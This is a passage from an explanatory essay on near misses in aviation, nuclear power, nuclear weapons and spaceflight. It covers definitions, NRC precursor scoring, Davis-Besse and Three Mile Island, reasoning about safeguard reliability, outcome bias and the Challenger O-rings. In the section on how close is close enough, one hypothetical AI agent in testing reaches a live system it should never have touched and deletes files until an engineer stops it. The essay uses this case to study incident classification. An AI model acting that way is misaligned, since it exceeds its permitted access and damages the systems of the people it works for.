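# Near misses in high-risk systems: how they are recognised, reported and found later

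## What counts as a near miss

A near miss is an event that had a real chance of causing a specified harm but did not, because of luck, a safeguard or both. In January 1961, a United States B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. The force of the break-up started their arming sequences, but neither bomb exploded. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a single switch stopped the bomb that came closest to exploding.

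Airlines, nuclear forces, space agencies and AI developers all run systems whose worst accidents are rare but very harmful, so the people responsible need to learn from more than accidents. International aviation rules therefore require states to investigate some events that did little or no damage. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022), a paper for fellow investigators, explains that lessons from these events can prevent later accidents that injure people. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries to see how incident reporting might work for general-purpose AI, the class of systems that includes large language models. They found that writers on AI governance don't agree on a definition of "incident", and that definitions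 from older industries also differ considerably.

### Near to which harm

The term "near miss" means little unless the harm is specified. The 1961 Goldsboro B-52 crash was a near miss only with respect to a nuclear explosion, and was an accident in terms of lives and aircraft lost. Three of the bomber's crew died, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *1961 Goldsboro B-52 crash*.

Even before the crash, officials were worried about different harms. In 1958, as bombs with the nuclear material permanently sealed inside entered service, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation a "negligible factor". Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was concerned that a crash could set off the conventional explosive in the bomb and scatter plutonium, which might force an evacuation. Such a crash would be an accident by Strauss's measure and a near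 miss by the Joint Chiefs' measure, provided that a nuclear explosion had been a real possibility. A 1959 study from Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, published by the National Security Archive, described a third harm, which was that other people might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a nuclear war. In that case the explosion would be an initiating event, meaning the fault, error or action that starts a sequence which could end in an accident.

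Which events appear on a list of near misses depends on the harm its compilers choose to study. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a Chatham House study, describes thirteen incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. It includes only cases in which someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. Lewis and colleagues deliberately left weapons accidents, such as Goldsboro, to other writers, so their list undercounts nuclear near misses as a whole.

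### Hazards, precursors, false alarms and accidents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, defines an incident as an occurrence, other than an accident, that "affects or could affect the safety of operation" of an aircraft. It defines an accident as one involving death or serious injury, significant structural damage or a missing aircraft. The definition of an incident is wide enough to cover both a near collision and much smaller problems. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a study of airline near misses that took this definition as its starting point. ICAO also has a narrower category, the serious incident, in which circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". This is the closest aviation equivalent of a near miss. *ICAO severity classifications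 for occurrences*, from the Dutch air traffic control organisation LVNL, includes an ICAO note that a serious incident differs from an accident only in its result.

Wei and Heim divide the path to harm from AI into four stages. A hazard is a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm. It becomes a "situation" in an environment where the harm could happen. The last two stages are the near miss and the harm event. In their example of a near miss, an AI system generates a political deepfake for a user, but social media platforms remove it before it spreads. If we extend the example, the model's ability to make such fakes is the hazard, its public release creates the situation, and a fake that does spread is the harm event. The main distinction is between conditions and events, and it matters in practice because people find them in different ways. Testers can discover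 a hazard by probing a model before anything has gone wrong, but someone has to look at what happened to find a near miss.

Other bodies use different definitions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in its guidance on chemical accidents, counts a near miss as a kind of incident. In its definitions for AI, an incident requires actual harm, and an event that could plausibly have led to harm is a "hazard". The deepfake that platforms caught in time would therefore be an incident under the first definition but a hazard under the second.

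A precursor is an event that contains part of the sequence leading to a known kind of accident. *Identification of serious incidents*, an ICAO presentation by Desjardin, describes an Airbus A320 that approached Paris-Charles de Gaulle in May 2022 with an altimeter pressure setting of 1011 instead of 1001, which put it below its proper path. If the crew had caught the error while still high up, the event would have been only a precursor. It was a near miss because they broke off the approach at low height, before the runway and without having seen the ground. Some near misses are not precursors, because nobody has yet seen the kind of accident they were heading for.

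A false alarm is a warning of a danger that does not exist, whereas in a near miss the danger was real. People easily confuse the two because neither ends in harm. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, observes that most people see near misses as false alarms until a disaster happens. A false alarm can still become a near miss of a different harm if acting on the warning would have caused that harm.

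### How close is close enough

"A real chance" is the vague part of the definition, and ICAO has made it somewhat easier to apply. Under its guidance since July 2020, investigators consider whether there is a credible scenario in which the incident could have escalated to an accident, and whether the remaining defences were effective or limited. Defences were effective if several would have had to fail together for an accident to happen, and limited if few or none remained or if only "providence" prevented the accident. An event with a credible accident scenario and limited defences is a serious incident. Hong Kong's investigators, the AAIA, use almost the same wording. They consider only the defences that worked and any still in place behind them.

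The Australian Transport Safety Bureau uses engine failure to show how the answers vary for one initiating event. If the only engine of a light aircraft stops over a city, a forced landing will very likely cause injury and damage, so the defences are limited. The same failure over an airfield leaves effective defences. If a jet airliner loses one of its two engines in cruise, the most credible outcome is that it diverts and lands, which is not an accident. The Bureau adds that the scenario has to be realistic, because otherwise investigators would have to treat every incident as a potential catastrophe.

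By this test, an event is a near miss if it got as far as the last safeguard, even if that safeguard stopped it. If the first of several safeguards stopped the event, it is an ordinary incident. This distinction helps with three cases that the definition alone leaves unclear.

A false missile warning that officers dismiss within minutes is a false alarm about an enemy attack, but it may also be a near miss for a retaliatory launch. That depends on how many independent checks remained between the warning and a launch, not on how quickly the officers dismissed it. If several remained, the event was an incident of a kind that any warning system produces now and then. If only one officer's judgement remained, it was a near miss. Lewis and colleagues include three false warnings in their list: an exercise tape that American operators mistook for reality in 1979, a faulty computer chip in 1980,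 and a technical error at the Soviet centre Serpukhov-15 in 1983. They write that individuals have on several occasions averted disaster, "often in disobedience of protocol". If someone had to break the rules to prevent a launch, the safeguards in those rules had already been exhausted.

A faulty part that has never failed is a hazard, or a situation if it is in service, because nothing has happened yet. In a case documented by the National Security Archive, Sandia's experts found in the mid-1970s that they could not predict how likely some weapons were to detonate in abnormal conditions such as an accident, and picked out four types for urgent attention. Senior officials reasoned that, since no accidental detonation had occurred, they could commission more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. But a part may have never failed only because it has never been tested. If a bomber carrying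 such a weapon burns on a runway and the weapon does not detonate, the fire is an event. It is also a near miss if the heat could have triggered the fault, but nobody can judge that without knowing about the fault.

The last case concerns an AI agent, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Suppose an agent being tested reaches a live system it should never have touched and deletes a few files before an engineer stops it. That is already a small harm event, even though it happened in a test, because Wei and Heim apply their definitions at every stage of a model's life on the grounds that a model can do harm before release. Whether it was also a near miss of something worse depends on what limited the damage. It was if the agent had permission to delete the whole database and happened to pick a minor folder, but probably not if its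 permissions covered only that folder. Credible scenarios are harder to establish for agents than for aircraft. Investigators know from long experience how an engine failure turns into a crash, while developers have much less to go on when they judge what a misbehaving agent might have done next.

### Luck and safeguards

A sequence of events leading towards an accident may be stopped by a safeguard, which is a device, procedure or person meant to stop it, or by luck, which is anything nobody had arranged for that purpose. Definitions of a near miss differ over whether both should count. The OECD's chemical guidance includes a sequence interrupted "by a planned control measure or by chance", while *How Near‐Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) keeps the term for disasters that fail to happen by chance. The broader definition is more practical because the narrower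 one would require an investigator to establish that luck was responsible before opening the investigation needed to find that out.

In principle, investigators could tell whether luck or a safeguard prevented harm by rerunning the event with small changes. Unlike luck, a good safeguard would prevent harm in nearly every rerun. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration uses a similar idea when it describes a near miss as an event where "a slight shift in time or position" could easily have caused damage or injury. But real events happen only once, and the visible result is the same whether luck or a safeguard prevented the harm.

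At Goldsboro, a safeguard prevented a bomb from detonating, but it was partly luck that the safeguard still worked. Informed people disagreed about which to credit. Sandia's analysis found that the switch on the nearly detonated bomb was in the "safe" position and worked as designed. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, attributed the escape to chance, "literally the failure of two wires to cross". There is evidence for his view. The National Security Archive notes that the same switch had failed in other incidents, and that the crash impact turned the second bomb's switch to "armed", although other damage kept that bomb from coming close to detonation. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) reported an analysis by Parker Jones of Sandia, who found that one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms did not work in the air and that the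 break-up had disabled two more.

The second attempt to land at Paris is even harder to classify. The crew again flew too low and set off an altitude alarm, and they corrected their path once they could see the runway. Looking for the runway is part of a pilot's job, but how soon it comes into view depends on the weather.

Even a large number of near misses may not show whether an operation is dangerous or skilfully run. The airline study that Georgetown University describes cites a month of ground surveillance data from four American airports. Aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 40 times in about 483,000 interactions, but no two aircraft collided on a taxiway. Atlanta had the most cases, 21, while Memphis had the highest rate, about 30 per 100,000 interactions, against about 5 at John F. Kennedy in New York. The study raises the question of whether Atlanta's figures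 pointed to a greater risk of collision or to greater skill at handling aircraft close together, and the counts are consistent with both.

### Five steps before anyone learns

People can learn from a near miss only if someone notices the event, recognises it as a near miss and reports it. The record then has to survive, and someone who can act on it has to find it. Each of these five steps can fail separately.

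In one of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's examples, two aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other before the controller sees the conflict. If the crews miss it as well, nobody reports it. People may also notan event but misunderstand it, as when they take a real danger for a false alarm. Others may understand what happened and still keep quiet, and Wei and Heim point out that the prospect of a fine deters people from reporting to a regulator. They cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation authority's reporting systems, but pilots have little reason to fear blame for these collisions.

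A report can also survive but have too little detail to be useful, which Wei and Heim say is often true of reports in public databases of AI incidents. In other cases, the records are good, but the people who need them may not have them. Carl Carlson, a physicist at Sandia, one of the laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, studied weapon safety in 1959. He had to collect accident data from armed services that were reluctant to supply it, and he recommended a regular channel to pass all such information to the Atomic Energy Commission.

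The steps can happen in a different order. Surveillance equipment at the four airports recorded every close approach, whether or not a pilot or controller noticed it, and analysts counted them afterwards. The discovery lag is the time between an event and its recognition as a near miss by people able to learn from it. It can be a few minutes, or several decades if the record is secret or nobody has reason to open it.

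## What a near miss says about the chance of disaster

How often a system has disasters depends on how often dangerous sequences start and how often nothing stops them. As a formula:

accident rate = rate of initiating events × probability that every safeguard fails

Suppose a plant has ten initiating events a year and two safeguards, each of which fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together one time in 10,000, and the plant should expect an accident about once in a thousand years. But safeguards often share a weakness. If the second one fails half the time when the first has failed, the plant should expect an accident about once every twenty years, even though each safeguard still fails only one time in a hundred overall.

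The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's civilian reactors, has recorded such shared weaknesses. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes a case at the Kewaunee reactor in November 1975. Resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of the pumps that supply cooling water in an emergency. The plant had both electric and steam-driven pumps so that a power failure wouldn't disable them all, but the beads clogged the strainers of both kinds.

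A near miss is evidence about both parts of the formula. It adds one to the count of initiating events, and it shows which safeguards failed and which held. The added event can raise the estimated chance of disaster, while the safeguards that held can lower it.

### How the NRC scores a near miss

In 1978, a committee that had reviewed a major study of reactor risk recommended that the regulator use the study's methods to analyse precursors as they appeared. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the resulting Accident Sequence Precursor programme to the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The harm the programme measures is core damage, which happens when reactor fuel overheats.

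The programme starts with the reports that plant operators must send to the NRC after certain events. Idaho National Laboratory reads them, usually 100 to 200 a year, and picks out those that meet at least one of several criteria. These include a leak of reactor coolant, a loss of power from the grid, the failure of a safety system, and anything else that an experienced reviewer thinks could have led to core damage. The laboratory screens out about 85% of the reports at this stage.

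An NRC analyst then examines the rest more closely. Sometimes a rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions is enough to show that the risk was small. If not, the analyst uses a computer model of that plant, which sets out the combinations of failures that would damage the core. The analyst changes the model to match the event, so equipment that failed on the day also fails in the model, while equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing. The analyst also considers whether the crew could have repaired something or found another way to cool the reactor. A second analyst checks the work, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment, and the NRC publishes the result.

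The calculation depends on whether an event occurred that could have started an accident, such as a loss of power. If one did, the result is the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that core damage would follow from that event. If a safety system was out of order but not needed, the result is the increase in the probability of core damage over the time it was unavailable. A backup generator therefore scores higher if it was faulty for three months than for a day.

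An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. The NRC calls a precursor important at one in ten thousand and significant at one in a thousand, and it reports significant precursors to Congress. "Precursor" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use, because an event must reach a minimum score as well as resemble a known accident.

For events that set off a sequence, the NRC's threshold is either one in a million or the probability of core damage from an unrecoverable loss of one of the plant's normal means of removing heat, whichever is larger. In March 2024, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire, the reactor shut down automatically, and some safety equipment had to run on a diesel generator. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the chance of core damage was about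 six in a million, but the threshold for that plant was 18 in a million, so the fire wasn't a precursor.

The programme can also change the score of an event that seemed harmless. In one of the NRC's examples, a reactor shuts down and everything the crew needs works. Twenty days later, a backup cooling system fails a test, and engineers work out that it would also have failed on the day of the shutdown. The analysts therefore score the shutdown as more dangerous than anyone knew at the time.

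### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio closed a valve that supplied water to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. According to Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an account by the shift supervisor on duty, the reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and the pressure rose until a relief valve opened to let some of the water out. The relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open.

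The relief valve was on top of the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. Water was escaping from the reactor, but because the leak was at the top of the tank, the level in the tank went up. The operators apparently took the rising level to mean the reactor had plenty of water, and they interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding more. About twenty minutes after the valve stuck, someone closed a second valve behind it and stopped the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

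Several people recognised the danger. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had built the reactor, wrote an internal memorandum warning that if the event had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, with possible damage to the fuel. In January 1978 an NRC official warned that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the same combination of rising level and falling pressure, and his analysis went to Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety. The company and the NRC also investigated the event itself, but neither told the other plants what their operators should do.

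On 28 March 1979, the same type of valve stuck open on another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. The leak went on for more than two hours. As at Davis-Besse, the level in the pressuriser misled the operators, and they cut the flow of emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

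Only the last of the five steps needed to learn from a near miss failed, because the lesson didn't reach the crews who could have used it. The event was also better evidence about other plants than about Davis-Besse. If one crew had misread the pressuriser level, crews with the same sort of reactor and training would probably do so too, so a safeguard everyone relied on was weaker than it looked.

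The precursor score measures how close an event came to core damage, not how useful its lesson was. The 1977 event had the most useful lesson, but the NRC later gave it a score of one in a thousand, just high enough to count as a significant precursor. A fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, which started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, scored four in ten. A 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California scored three in ten.

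The NRC lists 36 significant precursors from before the accident at Three Mile Island, including one at the same reactor eleven months earlier. Their scores add up to about 0.96, so a set of events like these would damage about one reactor core on average, although none of these 36 did. The Browns Ferry fire and the Rancho Seco failure make up 0.7 of that total, and the NRC says the simpler calculations it used then may have overstated some risks. Even so, the total is far higher than it should have been if such accidents were very unlikely, as the industry believed.

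The commission reached a similar conclusion using the Reactor Safety Study, a government estimate of reactor risks from the mid-1970s. The study had already shown that small leaks were much more likely than the large ones on which the NRC concentrated, and could do as much harm. The commission compared the study's probabilities with more than 400 reactor-years of American operation and concluded that an accident like this "should have been expected". But nobody could have added up the precursor scores before the accident, because the NRC set up the precursor programme only afterwards and released the programme's first major report in 1982.

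### What ten successes prove

A long run of near misses without a disaster is evidence that the safeguards are good, but it is weaker evidence than most people would guess. The example below uses invented numbers to show the reasoning.

Suppose a safeguard is either weak and stops 90% of initiating events, or strong and stops 99.9%, and the two are equally likely at the start. The safeguard then stops ten events in a row.

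A weak safeguard has a 0.9 chance of stopping each event, so its chance of stopping all ten is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.9¹⁰ = 0.349

For a strong safeguard, the chance is:

0.999¹⁰ = 0.990

Because the two were equally likely to begin with, we can compare these figures directly. The probability that the safeguard is weak is its share of the total:

0.349 ÷ (0.349 + 0.990) = 0.26

Ten successes out of ten have therefore reduced the probability of a weak safeguard from 50% to 26%.

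To find the risk in the next ten events, we need the chance of at least one failure in each case. This is 1 − 0.349 = 0.651 for a weak safeguard and 1 − 0.990 = 0.010 for a strong one. We then weight each by how likely it now is:

(0.26 × 0.651) + (0.74 × 0.010) = 0.177

The chance of at least one disaster in the next ten events is about 18%, down from 33% before the first ten successes. That is still high for a safeguard that has never failed, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the safeguard was always weak and the first ten events went well by luck.

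It would take 45 successes in a row to bring the probability of a weak safeguard below 1%. A failure is much more informative. If the safeguard failed to stop the eleventh event, the probability that it was weak would rise from 26% to 97%, because a weak safeguard is a hundred times more likely to fail than a strong one. An organisation that learns only from accidents must suffer serious harm to get this evidence.

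The calculation assumes that the ten events were equally hard to stop and that people know only whether the safeguard worked, but they can usually find out more. If an investigator finds that the safeguard barely held in three of the ten events, those three successes may be evidence of weakness. Analysts in the precursor programme use this kind of detail when they ask what was left to prevent core damage and how likely that was to fail.

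### Why ratios and counts mislead

The best-known attempt to estimate the risk of accidents directly from the number of near misses is Heinrich's triangle. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers have often drawn these figures as a triangle and treated them as a law, expecting fewer small events at the bottom to mean fewer disasters at the top.

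But the ratio of near misses to accidents depends on how good the safeguards are. In the example above, there would be nine near misses for every accident with the weak safeguard and 999 with the strong one, so a high ratio may be a good sign. If a factory improves its safeguards, some events that would have been accidents become near misses, and the number of near misses rises as the factory becomes safer. The count also rises if more sequences start, which is a bad sign, or if people become more willing to report near misses, even if the danger hasn't changed.

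The triangle also assumes that small and large events have the same causes. Sometimes they do, as at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. But preventing workers from slipping on the stairs doesn't make a relief valve less likely to stick, and a falling injury rate could give a company false confidence about the valve.

Even events of the same kind differ greatly in importance. The NRC's figures for 2015 to 2024 include 74 precursors, and two of them, both losses of power from the grid, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Preventing the other 72 would have reduced the number of precursors by 97% but the risk by only about a third. Judging managers on the number of precursors would therefore give them a strong reason to address the less important ones first.

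### The events nobody has found

Every count leaves out the near misses that nobody has discovered. Suppose there were 100 initiating events, of which a safeguard stopped 99 and one became an accident. If the records include the accident but only nine of the near misses, the safeguard appears to stop 90% of events when it stops 99%, and initiating events appear to be a tenth as common as they are. The two errors cancel out, so the records still give the right number of accidents. But they point to the wrong remedy, because they make the safeguard look poor and initiating events look rare.

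The errors don't cancel out if there has been no accident yet. Analysts then have to use other evidence, such as tests or an engineering model, to estimate how likely the safeguards are to fail, and multiply that probability by the number of events they know about. If they know about a tenth of the events, their estimate of the risk is a tenth of what it should be. The worst kinds of disaster usually haven't happened yet, so near misses that analysts don't know about matter most for them.

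The NRC has one of the most thorough systems of its kind, but it still misses some events. In 2024, its analysts looked at 24 of the 165 reports they received and found nine precursors. An inspection found a tenth precursor, the failure of a diesel generator at Waterford, which the plant hadn't reported. Plants don't usually have to report the failure of one part of a system that has a spare. Analysts search at most a year of other reports for faults that overlapped with the event they are analysing, and they don't redo an analysis once it is complete.

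The rules for choosing events have changed as well. In the 1970s and 1980s the programme usually dropped failures that left a backup working. The NRC has since found that some of these exceed its threshold, so it now thinks its precursor counts for those decades are probably too low. The recorded rate of precursors has fallen a great deal since then, and the real fall was probably even larger. A regulator that improved its detection could mistake the extra precursors it found for evidence that its reactors were becoming more dangerous.

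### Two readings of the nuclear record

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite many near misses. Bruno Tertrais, a French nuclear strategist, takes this as evidence that the safeguards worked. In his view, false alarms and accidents were to be expected, and each time the procedures, the equipment and the caution of the people in charge were enough to prevent them from leading to nuclear use. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House study of near nuclear use, thinks that luck was also needed and that most people underrate it. In that study, Lewis and colleagues argue that a shared belief in deterrence isn't the only plausible explanation for the absence of nuclear war. They conclude that inadvertent use is more probable than was widely believed.

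The record alone can't settle this. In the example of the weak and strong safeguards, the starting assumption was that both were equally likely. If we change it, the same ten successes lead to very different conclusions:

| Probability of a weak safeguard at the start | After ten successes | Chance of a disaster in the next ten events |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 3% |
| 50% | 26% | 18% |
| 90% | 76% | 50% |

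Ten near misses will reassure someone who starts with Tertrais's confidence in the system but leave someone who starts with Pelopidas's doubts still alarmed, and both will have reasoned correctly. Lewis and colleagues' list is not much longer, at thirteen cases, and a safeguard that stops only 90% of events would stop all thirteen about a quarter of the time.

Counting years without a nuclear war, instead of near misses, doesn't help much in estimating the chance of one. If the chance had been 1% a year since 1945, the world would have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war, compared with 92% if it had been 0.1% a year. The lower yearly chance fits the record better, but only by a factor of about two. The difference matters for the future because, at 1% a year, a nuclear war in the next century is more likely than not. Scouras points out in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear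 War* (2021) that with any constant yearly risk, the chance of a war eventually happening approaches certainty if the risk continues for long enough.

Better evidence has to come from the details of each case, especially what was left to prevent a launch. Even then, the same facts can support either view. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Soviet procedure required three officers to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded the captain to surface instead. The rule supports Tertrais's view because it was a safeguard, but it only gave Arkhipov a say. Another officer in his place might have agreed to fire, which supports Pelopidas.

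The known cases are also a poor sample. *Historical Case Study*, Bennett's chapter in the book edited by Scouras, lists twelve situations in which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons and thirteen that came close to accidental or unauthorised use. His thirteen differ from the Chatham House list because his rules also cover events such as a loss of control over nuclear weapons during a coup. He treats the known cases as a lower limit because states have strong reasons to hide near misses, much of the evidence is secret, and in some cases even the people who nearly caused a launch may not have realised it. He adds that people occasionally have reasons to exaggerate a near miss.

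Finding more near misses wouldn't automatically support Pelopidas's argument. Each one would show that dangerous sequences start more often than we thought, but also that something stopped this one. If historians found fifty false alarms that officers had dismissed at the first of several checks, that would be good evidence that the checks work. If they found five cases in which every check had failed and a launch didn't happen for some unrelated reason, that would be evidence that the checks don't work.

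Pelopidas has the stronger argument about reliability. Even if safeguards stopped most of the known near misses, as Tertrais argues, this doesn't show that they are reliable enough. With consequences this severe, their reliability would have to be closer to 99.9% than to 90%, and a dozen or so successes can't distinguish the two with much confidence. If both were equally likely at the outset, thirteen successes would still leave a probability of about 20% that the safeguard was only 90% reliable. The record can't show that luck was decisive either, so the case for Pelopidas's view also depends on what historians find in the individual cases.

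## Why people inside an organisation read near misses as successes

Analysts can count or score a near miss only if someone has recognised it, and the people closest to an event often fail to. They see that the aircraft landed or the spacecraft sent back its data, and record a success. One cause is outcome bias, which can distort a single judgement. People judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by the risk it carried at the time. Another is the normalisation of deviance, which usually takes years and involves many people, most of them careful. They gradually accept a departure from the design or the rules because nothing bad has followed.

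### Judging a decision by its result

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, with their results, and asked them to judge the decisions. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, so the result shouldn't have affected their ratings, but they rated the same medical decision higher when it had turned out well. However, the first of the five studies had only 20 participants, and each rated both versions of a case, so some remembered their first answer and repeated it.

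Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated that study online with 692 people and showed each person only one version. In the scenario, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Participants rated the decision to operate on a scale from −3 to 3. When a physician made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. When the patient made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These are large effects by the usual standards of psychology.

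Not all of this was accidental, because most participants thought they should take the outcome into account. But the outcome also influenced participants who said it shouldn't, although the estimate for this group is much less precise. In ordinary life it is sensible to pay attention to results, because we rarely know everything a decision-maker knew, and a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. The experiments removed that reason, but the bias remained.

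In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. In one version the manager's decisions led to success, in another they led to failure, and in the third, a near miss, only good luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager in the near miss about the same as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed.

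Near misses and failures can come from identical decisions, so a fair judge of those decisions would have rated the lucky manager about the same as the one who failed. Dillon and Tinsley describe rating the lucky manager higher as a lost opportunity for both the manager and the organisation. It could also affect who runs the next mission, if an organisation promotes people on their results.

### Feeling safer at the same odds

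In their second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants ran a simulated rover, entering its operations day by day, and could see estimates of the likely wheel damage on the screen. Student participants could earn payoffs. According to the online supplement, both groups received the same information about failures, but one group also read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. This group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

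This could have been reasonable, since a success is some evidence of a good safeguard. But in the earlier example of weak and strong safeguards, a single success would reduce the probability that the safeguard is weak only from 50% to 47%, and the chance that the next event ends in disaster from 5.1% to 4.8%. If an investigation showed that luck had prevented the harm and the safeguard had done nothing, even that small reduction would be unjustified.

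Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this explanation didn't fit well, because their participants felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely. The researchers suggest that people work out probabilities by following rules but sense danger through associations, and that a near miss leads them to associate the hazard with things going well. If the researchers are right, giving people more accurate probabilities may not make them more careful.

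### A disaster avoided or a disaster that almost happened

Some near misses do frighten people. In *How Near‐Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin studied why some do and others don't, using three situations: a household deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise during hurricane season, and an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. People who saw an earlier escape as a disaster that hadn't occurred underestimated the danger and took more risks. This effect was weaker among people who saw it as a disaster that had almost happened, and they took more precautions.

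*Close encounters*, Dillon's short summary of this research, calls the reassuring kind of near miss "resilient" and the alarming kind "vulnerable". Suppose a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a town. One resident remembers that the house withstood the storm, while another remembers that a tree came down a metre from the bedroom. The second resident is more likely to prepare for the next hurricane.

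Dillon compares people who had an alarming near miss with people who had a reassuring one. On AIHA's reading of the research, people who had an alarming near miss take no more precautions than people who know of no near miss. A vivid account of what almost happened may therefore remove a false sense of security without making people unusually careful.

In gambling experiments, players treat narrowly avoiding a large penalty as a distinct kind of event, perhaps because they can see how close the penalty was. Engineers often can't see how close a machine that worked came to failing. To find out, someone has to examine the parts or work out what would have happened in slightly different conditions, and people have little reason to do that after a success.

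A hospital study suggests that how staff interpret a near miss also affects whether they report it. *Resilience vs. vulnerability* (Jung, 2021) found that staff who treat cancer with radiation did not process and report all near misses in the same way. A summary of the study, *Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them*, explains that staff can see a near miss either as almost making a huge mistake or as catching an error and delivering good care. Whether staff felt safe speaking up mattered for reporting when harm had nearly happened, but hardly at all when it only could have happened.

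### The shuttle's O-rings

On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch and all seven of its crew died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to explain why the launch went ahead.

Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint, with the secondary ring as a backup for the primary. The design made no allowance for hot gas damaging either ring. But NASA recovered boosters from the sea after launch, so engineers could see what the gas had done.

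| Flight | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Flights continued |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged primary rings in two joints | Engineers set out how much damage a ring could take, and reviewers accepted that more would occur |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, soot had passed the primary rings in two joints | Reviewers accepted that it could happen again |
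| April 1985 | Gas had eaten 0.171 inches into a primary ring that never sealed, and had reached the secondary ring | NASA formally restricted launches, then waived the restriction for each flight |

Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly noticed damage, officially acknowledged that the risk might have increased, studied the evidence, decided that the risk was acceptable and let the shuttle fly. When it came back safely, they could cite the flight as another success at the next review.

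The 1984 decision shows how careful work could lead people to accept more damage. Engineers calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In laboratory tests, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held a pressure about three times as high as the booster's. This gave them a reason to keep flying, but they were now allowing a certain amount of damage when the design had allowed none. Fourteen months later, the damage to one ring was almost twice the calculated maximum. Engineers blamed a ring that had been faulty from the start, so they kept their general view that the joints were safe.

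NASA officially stopped treating the secondary ring as a reliable backup in 1982, because the joint could flex under pressure and leave a gap, but people continued to cite it as a reason for confidence. Some NASA officials also said that gas had eroded a ring only a third of the way to its centre, and that this left a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings weren't meant to erode at all, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

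On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F (12°C) or above. This was the temperature of the January 1985 flight, on which soot had passed two primary rings. Even the engineers opposing the launch were using a near miss as their standard for safety. NASA's managers challenged the recommendation, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and Challenger launched in near-freezing temperatures.

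### Foam on the wing

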